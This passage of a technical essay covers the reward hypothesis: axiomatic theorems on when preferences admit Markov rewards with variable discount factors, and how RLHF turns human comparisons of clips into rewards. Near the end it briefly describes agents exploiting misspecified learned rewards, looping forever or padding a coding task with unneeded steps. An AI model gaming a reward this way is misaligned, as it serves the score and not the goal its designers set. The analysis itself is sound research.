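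A single reward with a minimum is enough only if no random mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Alice's task fails this test. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between 12 and 21, it is equally likely to take either action in each room, and the same is true if it tosses a coin to choose between 11 and 22. Any Markov reward therefore gives the two coin tosses the same expected return, as Fishburn's additive independence requires, but Alice prefers the first.

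The method may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. With two acceptable policies in the small environments above, that could mean 79 rewards, although one reward and its minimum can often rule out several policies at once. Miura gives no algorithm for finding the rewards. The minimums also leave all acceptable policies unranked. Adding another reward to maximize would rank them, but Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate independence and continuity.

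## 2019 to 2026: the theorems that say when a reward function exists

The two-room counterexamples show that some preferences have no Markov reward, but not which preferences have one. Three papers answered that question with axioms. In the earliest, from 2019, Pitis used axioms about preferences to derive the kind of variable discount factors that some reinforcement learning researchers were already using. All three papers keep the vNM axioms, add conditions about time, and arrive at something more general than the textbook discounted sum.

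### Preferences over a state and a policy

Pitis first had to decide what the preferences should compare. Histories are one candidate. Suppose a hiker takes a path along a crumbling edge and nothing happens. Someone comparing only histories must decide whether to judge the hike just by what happened or also by what might have happened, and the history doesn't include what the hiker would have done if the path had given way. Policies are another candidate, but one policy can be better than a second in one part of the world and worse elsewhere, so a preference between them depends on where the agent starts.

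Pitis therefore uses prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. All the uncertainty in a prospect is still unresolved, as in the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus. Pitis also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the starting state. The diner who wants variety violates this assumption if the state does not include last night's dinner.

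One can always satisfy the assumption by making the state more detailed. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same situation and the person ranks all continuations the same way after both. If the diner chooses among ten dishes and only dislikes repeating last night's, ten states are enough. Other preferences may need infinitely many. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) proves for finite horizons that a similar construction adds the least memory that still allows a step-by-step calculation. This construction merges two histories only if the person finds them equally good under every shared plan, and still does after any further step they share.

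Pitis's seven axioms are:

- Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. These are the vNM axioms in a version for strict preference. Negative transitivity means that if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies lead to exactly the same process from a given state, they are equally good there.
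- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks ways of continuing after an action just as it did before the action.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The axioms imply that every action a in every state s has a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount factor Γ(s, a) such that

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

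where s′ is the next state and Π is the policy from then on. This is Epstein's recursion with states and actions in place of consumption. Its proof does not use horizon continuity, which Pitis needs only for endless futures.

Nobody can observe most of the preferences this approach assumes, because an agent in one state never chooses between that state and another. Pitis asks the reader to imagine the choice from behind a veil of ignorance, and compares this position to that of a designer who can set an agent's internal state to anything. But Pitis admits that it is hard to find out anyone's actual preferences between prospects.

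### A walk along a cliff

Pitis uses an example to show that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. It can step down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns these utilities:

- Low path forever: 100
- Middle path forever: 0
- High path forever: 50
- From the middle path, down at once: 80
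- From the middle path, one step along it and then down: 70
- From the high path, straight down to the low path: 70
- From the high path, one step along it and then straight down: 60

Suppose the discount factor is always 0.9. Adding a step along the high path before a plan worth 70 gives a plan worth 60, so the step's reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Adding a step along the middle path before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so that step's reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Repeating a step forever is worth ten times its reward, which makes the high path worth −30 and the middle path worth −20. The designer values the high path at 50 and the middle path at 0, so these rewards reverse the designer's ranking.

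No other fixed discount factor helps. For any γ below 1, the high step's reward is 60 − 70γ and the middle step's is 70 − 80γ, which is 10(1 − γ) more. A step repeated forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ, so the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more than the high one.

Variable factors fit all the utilities. A step along the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. Staying there forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and one step followed by the descent is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and the corresponding values are then 0 and 70. These preferences could mean that the high path is pleasant in itself but makes the agent care less about what comes next.

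A fixed discount factor can still produce the best plan. Pitis proves that for any fixed factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right values for acting optimally after any first action. It is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

where U\* is the utility of acting optimally afterwards. The rewards of −3 and −2 come from this formula. To use it, however, the designer must already know the value of acting optimally, and the resulting rewards can misrank every plan except the best one.

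Such errors matter when the best plan becomes unavailable. Suppose a rockfall closes the low path while the agent is on the high one. With Pitis's variable factors, staying on the high path is worth 50 and moving permanently to the middle path is worth −2. With the fixed factor of 0.9, staying is worth −30 and moving is worth −20, so the agent leaves the path its designer prefers. An agent that never finds the best plan can make similar mistakes, and Pitis suggests that when preferences are complicated, every real agent may be too limited to find that plan.

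### Discount factors above one

Pitis's axioms also allow discount factors above 1. Meyer and Epstein had ruled these out by assuming that every conceivable history has a utility and that these utilities all lie between two fixed limits. For example, repeating a step fifty times with a factor of 1.2 would multiply a difference in utility by about 9,100.

Pitis, who objects that people need no preferences about impossible histories, works out an example on the cliff. A step along the high path now has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle path. From there it goes straight down, which is worth 80. The value X of trying to stay on the high path satisfies

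X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80)

so X is 182.5. An agent that stayed on the high path forever would collect 25 + 30 + 36 and so on without limit, but the probability of never tripping is 0. Because the agent stays up only half the time, each step multiplies the value of trying to stay there by 0.6 on average.

The example excludes impossible histories, but it also lets the utility of a possible history grow without limit as the agent walks farther along the high path before tripping. Anyone who requires the utilities of all possible histories to stay within fixed limits would therefore reject the example too. Pitis's reply still works for an action that can occur only a few times, such as an investment that can double twice but never again.

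Economists have relaxed the limit in a similar way. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Stachurski and Zhang let the discount factor depend on the state and require it to be below 1 only on average in the long run.

Factors above 1 can also cause problems for agents that choose at random. Many learning programs give every action some chance of being chosen, favor better actions, and add a bonus to a state's value for the freedom to choose there. This bonus conflicts with independence, because a random choice between two actions is then worth more than the average of their values. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) removes the conflict by applying the vNM axioms only to chance events in the environment and using separate axioms for the agent's own choices.

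In an example from that paper, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always choosing the safe action is worth 20. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so the best plan never takes the risky action. An agent that chooses at random sometimes takes it, and if its choices are random enough that an action worth 5 more than another is less than 6.75 times as likely, its values have no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes the example, because the far future would matter more and more to an agent that always took the risky action. A designer who sets variable discount factors by hand would have to check this condition.

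### A reward and a multiplier for every step

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) makes fewer assumptions. The preferences are over lotteries on finite histories, where a history is a chain of transitions from one state to the next. The paper adds one axiom to the vNM axioms, memorylessness, which requires that if two lotteries start from the same state, the person's ranking of them doesn't depend on the history that led to that state.

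Their theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when every transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

for every history h that can follow t. The proof again relies on the fact that two utility functions with the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in zero point and unit. The designer now needs two numbers for each transition instead of one for each history.

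Multipliers allow preferences that no plain sum can represent. Suppose a traveler can reach a city by the coast road or the motorway, then go to the opera or see a film. Taken alone, the coast road is worth 2, the motorway 1, the opera 5 and the film 4. But the coast road is exhausting, so the value of whatever follows it is multiplied by 0.1, while the motorway's multiplier is 1. The coast road followed by the opera is worth 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, and the motorway followed by the film is worth 1 + 4 = 5. The second trip is better although each of its parts is worse when taken alone. Her preferences are still memoryless, because she prefers the opera to the film whichever road she took.

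A stricter axiom, additivity, excludes this case. Suppose two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a future that begins with the coast road. Additivity requires that replacing the coast road with the motorway in both lotteries doesn't change the preference between them, even if they differ in everything else. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that all multipliers can then be 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards.

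The traveler's choices show why. A fair coin that gives the opera on heads and nothing on tails is as good as one that gives nothing on heads and the opera on tails. Now put the coast road before whatever heads gives, in both lotteries. By additivity she must remain indifferent, although one lottery now gives the coast road and the opera together or nothing at all, and the other gives one of the two. If m is the coast road's multiplier, this means that

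½(2 + m × 5) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 5

and so m = 1. Both lotteries offer an even chance of the coast road and an even chance of the opera, so this is the same indifference that Fishburn's additive independence requires. With her actual multiplier of 0.1, the traveler would prefer the lottery that never combines them, at 3.5 against 1.25.

This sum has no discount factor, but a chance that the environment stops after each step has the same effect as one. A 10 percent chance is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9, just as the chance of extinction supplied a discount factor for future generations.

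Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh could not apply Debreu's theorem as it stands, because it assumes that any outcome in one period can be combined with any outcome in another. A step that starts in the right room, for example, cannot directly follow one that ends in the left room. Under their additivity axiom, the traveler's preferences over trips that start at home also determine her preferences over trips that start in the city, because the opera's utility is the utility of the coast road and the opera together minus that of the coast road alone. This is useful in practice because nobody has to ask her to compare trips that begin in different places.

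Their strictest axiom, path-obliviousness, applies when only the starting and final states matter. They give chess and tennis as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where the way an athlete performs matters. Utility then becomes a difference of potentials:

u(history) = φ(final state) − φ(starting state)

If φ is 0 in the valley, 3 at a mountain hut and 10 at the summit, every route from the hut to the summit is worth 7. A climb from the valley to the summit and back is worth 0, the same as staying in the valley. A robot meant to go all the way around a grid could therefore get no credit for a complete lap, unless the state includes a lap counter.

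### What the reward hypothesis means

Sutton stated the reward hypothesis informally, so proving anything about it requires an interpretation. Bowling and colleagues give theirs as four assumptions:

- Goals: a goal is a preference relation over lotteries over finite histories. It does not refer to any particular environment.
- Policies: one policy is at least as good as another in an environment if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery over histories so far that it produces is always at least as good.
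- Sums: every possible step t, which consists of an observation and an action, has one reward r(t) and one discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high from some number of steps onwards.
- The hypothesis: for every goal, some choice of r and γ ranks policies in the same way as the goal does.

Under the third assumption, a constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a factor of 1 gives the undiscounted sum of rewards, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode.

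In this version, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. Bowling and colleagues also give a version for a designer whose observations differ from the agent's. The designer has preferences over what she observes and sends the agent rewards she has already discounted. After one step with a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 3 reaches the agent as 1.5. The number the agent receives therefore depends on what happened earlier, even though the designer's reward function is Markov.

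### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs an axiom that says how much a step changes the importance of what follows. Preferences alone do not contain amounts, but preferences over lotteries can express them. Suppose A is better than B by γ times as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = γ(u(C) − u(D))

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(A) + γu(D) = u(B) + γu(C)

Dividing by 1 + γ makes the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The original statement about amounts is therefore equivalent to the person being indifferent between the two lotteries.

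The axiom is Temporal Discount Indifference, which Bowling and colleagues write as Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires every step t to have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B over histories, the person is indifferent between these two:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

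If γ(t) is 1, both are fair coin tosses. The step t is equally likely in each, and the person doesn't mind whether it delays A or B, even if A is much better.

The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and this axiom exactly when there are r, γ and u such that u is 0 for the empty history, she ranks lotteries by expected u, and

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof from the axioms to the formula takes five lines:

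1. By the vNM theorem, some utility function u represents the preferences. Choose its zero point so that the empty history has utility 0.
2. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
3. Apply the new axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. The person is indifferent between "t then h, or nothing" and "t alone, or h", where the first option in each pair has probability 1/(1 + γ(t)).
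4. The expected utilities of these lotteries are equal, so [u(t followed by h) + γ(t) × 0]/(1 + γ(t)) = [r(t) + γ(t)u(h)]/(1 + γ(t)).
5. Multiply both sides by 1 + γ(t).

To prove the converse, start from the formula and average it over the histories in a lottery A. This gives u(t followed by A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and the same holds for B. So

u(t followed by A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) = u(t followed by B) − γ(t)u(B)

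Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the indifference that the axiom requires. The vNM axioms hold because the person ranks lotteries by expected utility.

For example, let step a have reward 2 and discount factor 0.5, and let step b have reward 3 and discount factor 1. Then

u(ab) = 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

u(ba) = 3 + 1 × 2 = 5

The order matters because a halves the value of everything after it. For step a, the probabilities in line 3 are 2/3 and 1/3. "a then b, or nothing" is worth 2/3 × 3.5 ≈ 2.33, and "a alone, or b" is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 2.33.

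We can also compute the discount factors from the utilities. The factor for a is (u(ab) − u(a))/u(b) = (3.5 − 2)/3 = 0.5, and the factor for b is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Changing the unit of utility changes the rewards but not these ratios. The preferences therefore determine the rewards up to a choice of unit. They also determine the discount factors exactly, unless every history is equally good, in which case any factors work. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

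### Where the counterexamples fail

The first two-room counterexample, in which the robot never enters one of the rooms, violates Bowling and colleagues' second assumption. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, although both produce the same lottery over histories of each length, so no axiom about histories is involved. Pitis excludes the same task with the axiom on unrealizable actions. The employer who cares how a guard would act in a fire has a reason to reject both the assumption and the axiom.

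The second counterexample violates Temporal Discount Indifference. Let A be action 2 in the right room and B be action 1 there. Alice prefers A if the robot took action 1 in the left room, and B if it took action 2. By the formula, the difference in utility between A and B is

γ(1)(u(A) − u(B)) after action 1

γ(2)(u(A) − u(B)) after action 2

where γ(1) and γ(2) are the factors for the two actions in the left room. Alice's preferences make the first difference positive and the second negative, which is impossible if neither factor is negative.

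Bowling and colleagues respond to psychologists' evidence of irrational choices by distinguishing a goal from the behavior of someone pursuing it, since people may pursue a rational goal badly. That is a fair reply for mistakes, but not for Alice or the diner who wants variety, because what they want depends on the past. The designer's version of the theorem is more useful for them. The designer's observations may include a small record of the past, such as last night's dinner, and the axiom then has to hold only for steps that include this record.

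### Zero discounts and zero rewards

A discount factor of 0 is useful for representing the end of a game, but it conflicts with memorylessness as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first stated it. A player normally prefers winning a point to losing one. After the final whistle, points no longer count and she is indifferent, so the whistle has changed her preference, which memorylessness forbids. Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom when the factor may be 0 or any positive number. But their proof that their axiom implies memorylessness assumes a positive factor, and the whistle example shows that this implication fails at 0.

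Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, fix this by giving the axiom two cases. Every event must either leave all preferences over what follows unchanged or make the person indifferent among everything that could follow. They call events of the second kind terminal, and these are exactly the events whose multiplier is 0.

The theorems also differ in their upper limit on the discount factor. Memorylessness allows discount factors above 1, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem covers objectives that Bowling and colleagues' theorem excludes. One example is the exponential utility of a total, which gives a reward of −2 a discount factor of about 1.22 when k is 0.1. Bowling and colleagues' limit comes from their definition of a cumulative sum, not from an argument about rational preferences like Meyer and Epstein's.

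Rewards of 0 cause a different problem. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs rewards and discount factors from preferences. It sorts all histories that consist of one step or of the same step twice, and estimates their utilities by searching for gambles that are as good as each one. It then computes

γ(t) = u(tt)/u(t) − 1

For step a, u(aa) is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the formula correctly gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. But if a step has reward 0, both utilities are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Rewards of 0 are common in practice. For example, a chess program that is rewarded only at the end of the game gets 0 for almost every move.

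Very small rewards are also a problem, because the algorithm finds utilities only to within a chosen tolerance. If u(t) is 0.02 and u(tt) is 0.03, the factor is 0.5. If an error of 0.01 raised u(tt) to 0.04, the factor would be 1.

Both problems can easily be fixed with a different second step, as in the earlier calculation with a and b. Let step c have reward 0 and discount factor 0.5. Then u(cb) = 1.5, and (1.5 − 0)/3 = 0.5. This works if at least one history has nonzero utility, and works best when that utility is large. The mistake is in the algorithm and does not affect the theorem.

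### When one policy counts as better

Bowling and colleagues' rule for comparing policies is a version of the overtaking criterion, and it can rank policies whose total rewards grow forever. If one policy loses 100 at the start and then earns 2 per step, while another earns 1 per step from the start, the first catches up after 100 steps and then stays ahead, so it ranks higher. More generally, Bowling and colleagues prove that without discounting, a policy with a higher average reward eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Like the overtaking criterion, the rule leaves two policies unranked if the lead keeps changing, even though the person can compare any two lotteries over finite histories.

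Pitis's horizon continuity can rank policies differently from Bowling and colleagues' rule. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, and one policy earns 2 in the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns 1 in every step. The first policy's discounted total is 2 from the first step onwards, while the second's is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching it. The first policy is ahead at every finite length, so it is strictly better under Bowling and colleagues' rule. Under horizon continuity, the value of an endless future is the limit of these totals, so the two policies are equally good.

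Abel and Ho call the "eventually better" rule a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but "just one choice". They suggest studying other ways to connect preferences over policies with preferences over outcomes. As an example, they cite agents that track a running total and can therefore pursue goals such as keeping it within a certain range.

### How these theorems differ from Koopmans's

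*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting that keeps infinite-horizon returns finite and helps their algorithms converge. The newer theorems treat it as economists do, but they reach a weaker conclusion than Koopmans, whose 1972 axioms imply one fixed discount factor. Memorylessness extends his stationarity axiom to lotteries, and together with the vNM axioms it makes the recursion linear. But the newer theorems have no replacement for his condition that a trade-off between the first two periods does not depend on what follows, so the discount factor may vary.

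The person who compares careful and reckless years satisfies every axiom in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, since her discount factors are 0.8 and 0.5. She still prefers two reckless years if nothing good follows and two careful years if something good does. So a Markov reward with variable discounting can exist even when preferences are not separable.

Because of this, two papers with nearly the same mathematics reach conclusions that sound opposed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that rewards alone may not be enough even for memoryless preferences, because each step also needs a multiplier. Bowling and colleagues count the multiplier as part of the cumulative sum and conclude that the reward hypothesis holds exactly under their axioms. The two groups disagree only about what Sutton meant by a sum, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's reading seems closer to his hypothesis, which mentions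 a single number per step. A designer can combine the two numbers into one by discounting each reward before sending it, but the result depends on earlier steps and is no longer a Markov reward.

A fixed discount factor requires a stronger axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if Temporal Discount Indifference holds with the same γ for every event, then γ is the discount factor throughout. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adopts a similar condition and calls it Fixed Discount Indifference.

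This axiom is harder to defend than memorylessness. The preferences on the cliff violate it, and so does a task whose final step has a factor of 0 while other steps have positive factors. A designer can often avoid the second problem by adding a final state that earns 0 forever. No similar change gives a and b the same factor, because a's is (3.5 − 2)/3 = 0.5 and b's is (5 − 3)/2 = 1. A designer who chooses one discount factor to make learning easier is assuming that this calculation would give the same answer for every step.

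## 2017 to 2026: the additive assumption in rewards learned from human judgments

Designers rarely know the full set of preferences that these theorems start from. They may be unable to write a reward for scrambling an egg, though they would recognize a well-scrambled one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore learned rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. Others had tried this on simpler problems, but Christiano and colleagues made it work for Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later used the same approach, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT and other language models. The formula that turns comparisons into rewards adds up the rewards within each clip, so the method assumes additive reward before anyone compares any clips.

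### From comparisons to rewards

A person watches two clips of a program's behavior, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit all the answers so far, while the program learns to maximize that estimate. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

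If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the estimated rewards in the two clips, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which resembles the way chess ratings predict who will win. Suppose the steps in clip A have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and those in clip B have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 3 and 2, so the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the figure to 71 percent. Training adjusts the network's rewards to make people's actual answers as probable as possible.

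In the vNM theorem, choices between gambles determine how far apart utilities are. When rewards are learned from human judgments, the spacing comes from inconsistency in those judgments. If they split 73 to 27 between two clips, the clips' utilities must differ by 1. A perfectly consistent judge would reveal only the order of the clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins a prize or loses 10 at even odds. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the winning clip first and the losing clip last whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

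### What the formula ignores

The formula makes preferences within a clip separable. Suppose the diner who wants variety judges clips of two evenings and always picks the varied one. She prefers Thai after Italian and Italian after Thai, and no pair of rewards for the two dinners fits both preferences. If the two comparisons come up equally often, the best fit gives the dinners the same reward and predicts that she will pick each clip half the time, so the method would treat her consistent taste as random error.

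Order within a clip does not matter either, because the formula has no discounting. Christiano and colleagues mention that one could add a discount factor or infer one from the answers. In clips of one or two seconds, discounting would probably make little difference.

The formula also ignores everything after the clip, which matters more. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the first car has received no penalty yet, while the second has received a small one. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

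Comparisons of equally long clips also cannot show whether a typical step is good or bad. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to every reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the formula predicts the same answers. But the agent now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip departs from good decisions. The regret of a step is the value of acting as well as possible from that point, minus the value of taking the step and acting as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. If nothing is left to chance, the sum simplifies to

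regret = best value at the start − (total reward in the clip + best value at the end)

The probability of preferring a clip then depends on the difference in regret instead of the difference in total reward.

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so its best value is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, which leaves a best value of −3 and a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other it takes two steps away, which leaves a best value of −7 and a regret of 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split, while the regret formula gives the clip that approaches the goal a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

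Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on 1,812 judgments from 50 people, who had first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Regret predicted the judgments better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to people's answers, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. These errors are roughly equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of 57, 54 and 50 percent, respectively.

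With batches of about 18 to 91 judgments, rewards learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward formula. With 180 or more judgments, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward formula. Without those comparisons, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

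These results don't count against additive reward as a description of goals, because the participants had been taught an additive goal in dollars and the regret formula also assumes an additive goal. The experiment shows how people turn such a goal into judgments about fragments of behavior. The regret formula also requires people to recognize good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task.

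### Why the wrong formula often works

The summed-reward formula has trained many capable systems, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Regret is also a sum over steps, so the usual method fits it easily, but the number the method learns for each step is the negative of that step's regret. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2.

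An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still behaves well, whatever the discount factor. In every situation, a best action earns 0 and any other action earns less, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always choosing a best action.

In practice, the highest estimate is not exactly 0 in every state, and the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the estimates. If every number in the example is 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Walking back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, and the agent never arrives. Knox and colleagues ran the method 1,080 times in small grids and compared using the numbers as rewards with taking the highest-rated action at each step. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best available loop's total reward predicted which approach would do better. Adding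 steps with reward 0 after the task ends reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The learned numbers also depend on the environment in which people made their judgments. If a new wall blocks the old route, a step that used to have no regret may now be a mistake. A designer who takes the numbers as a description of the goal could be misled even if the agent has behaved perfectly so far.

### Training people to fit the formula

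In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the human judgments instead of the formula. They reused the delivery task and compared each intervention with a control group.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Showing either quantity clearly moved people's judgments towards the matching formula. A designer can show these quantities only if they already know the reward, so the second experiment taught people to calculate total reward or regret themselves, with ten people in each group. Their judgments also moved towards the formula they had learned.

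When people learned the method with the van and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards, only training in summed reward had a clear effect. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and applying the method. The untrained group's judgments were also already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

The simplest intervention changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved judgments slightly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the task with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider where each path ended up moved judgments significantly towards regret, which was not the intended formula. The groups of nine or ten are small, and the statistical tests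 count each person's many judgments separately, so they probably overstate the significance of the results.

Most of the interventions also improved the learned rewards, though training in summed reward made them worse in the original task. It is less clear that designers should train people this way when the goal is not known in advance. A diner trained to add up the value of each dinner would give answers that fit the formula, but the learned reward would leave out her taste for variety, with no sign that anything was missing.

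Another option is to show people whole histories instead of clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole histories to correct a reward written by a designer. If two histories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, summed reward and regret predict the same answers. Using whole histories removes the problem of what happens after the clip, but the method still assumes that reward adds up across steps.

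### Rewards that depend on the history

Other researchers have dropped the Markov assumption. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step, so that a step's reward could depend on earlier ones. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, went further and replaced the sum with

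w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each reward r depends on the clip up to that step, and each weight w depends on the whole clip. Kim and colleagues introduced the weights because people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, as in the peak-end experiments.

They trained agents on rewards learned from real people's comparisons. The table gives average scores for three groups of simulated tasks, with the benchmark's own reward for comparison.

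| Tasks | Markov reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm, where the LSTM did worse than the Markov reward. The networks also differ in design, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to history alone. The benchmark's own reward needs no history, yet it has the highest average in every group. So these goals don't seem to depend on the past, and history seems to help mainly in interpreting people's judgments of clips.

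The agent also pursues something different from what the formula predicts. Kim and colleagues train it on the rewards r without the weights, which they can't calculate until the clip is over. If the weights capture something people care about, the agent ignores it.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that depend on history. In one, an agent must find a key, open a chest to get a sword, and pick up a shield before fighting a dragon. The designer writes an automaton, a small diagram of stages that records which parts of the task are complete. A program, rather than a person, then compares histories by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order and how close it is to the next one.

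The learned reward depends on the agent's situation and the automaton's current stage, so it is Markov once the state includes that stage. The diner's reward became Markov in the same way when the state included last night's dinner. The version that kept updating its reward learned more efficiently than the alternatives, including a hand-written reward, in two of four grid tasks and was competitive in the other two. But someone has to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that writing the automaton can be difficult for large tasks.

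### One score per answer or one per step

Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two complete answers to the same prompt. The learned reward is one score for the whole answer, so there is nothing to add up. The score can penalize repetition or reward a conclusion that follows from the opening, because it doesn't divide the answer into separately valued parts. The model may produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but if the last token earns the whole score and the others earn 0, the sum is still that score.

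When a conversation has several answers, the usual method does make an assumption about time. Suppose answering a vague question immediately scores 5 and leads to a next answer that scores 2, while asking for clarification scores 1 and leads to a next answer that scores 9. Asking for clarification has the higher total, 10 compared with 7, but a model trained to maximize each answer's score separately will answer immediately. Training this way amounts to using a discount factor of 0, and Knox and colleagues point out that developers have not explained that choice.

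They suggest that the scores may really measure regret. If judges already consider where each answer is likely to lead, they will prefer the clarifying question, and choosing the highest-scoring answer each time is correct without any change to the code. But the evidence that people judge by regret comes from judgments about delivery vans on a grid, and someone comparing two chatbot answers may not think about the next turn.

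Developers reintroduce additivity when they score each token, each step of an argument or each action in a long task, and then add the scores. How much this restricts the goals they can express depends on the scorer's input. If the input is the entire transcript, the scores can form a history-dependent reward, which can express any goal that obeys the vNM axioms and concerns only the transcript. If the input is only the latest step, the scorer has to give a coding agent the same credit for writing a useful test and for writing the same test again.

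The unknown overall level of reward is also a problem again. If an acceptable step earns 0.2 on average, a 30-step solution earns 6 and a 10-step solution earns 2, so the agent gains by adding unnecessary steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of preference formula to matter more as language models take on longer tasks, but to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely trained models on comparisons of multi-turn conversations.

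### Pooled judgments that no reward fits

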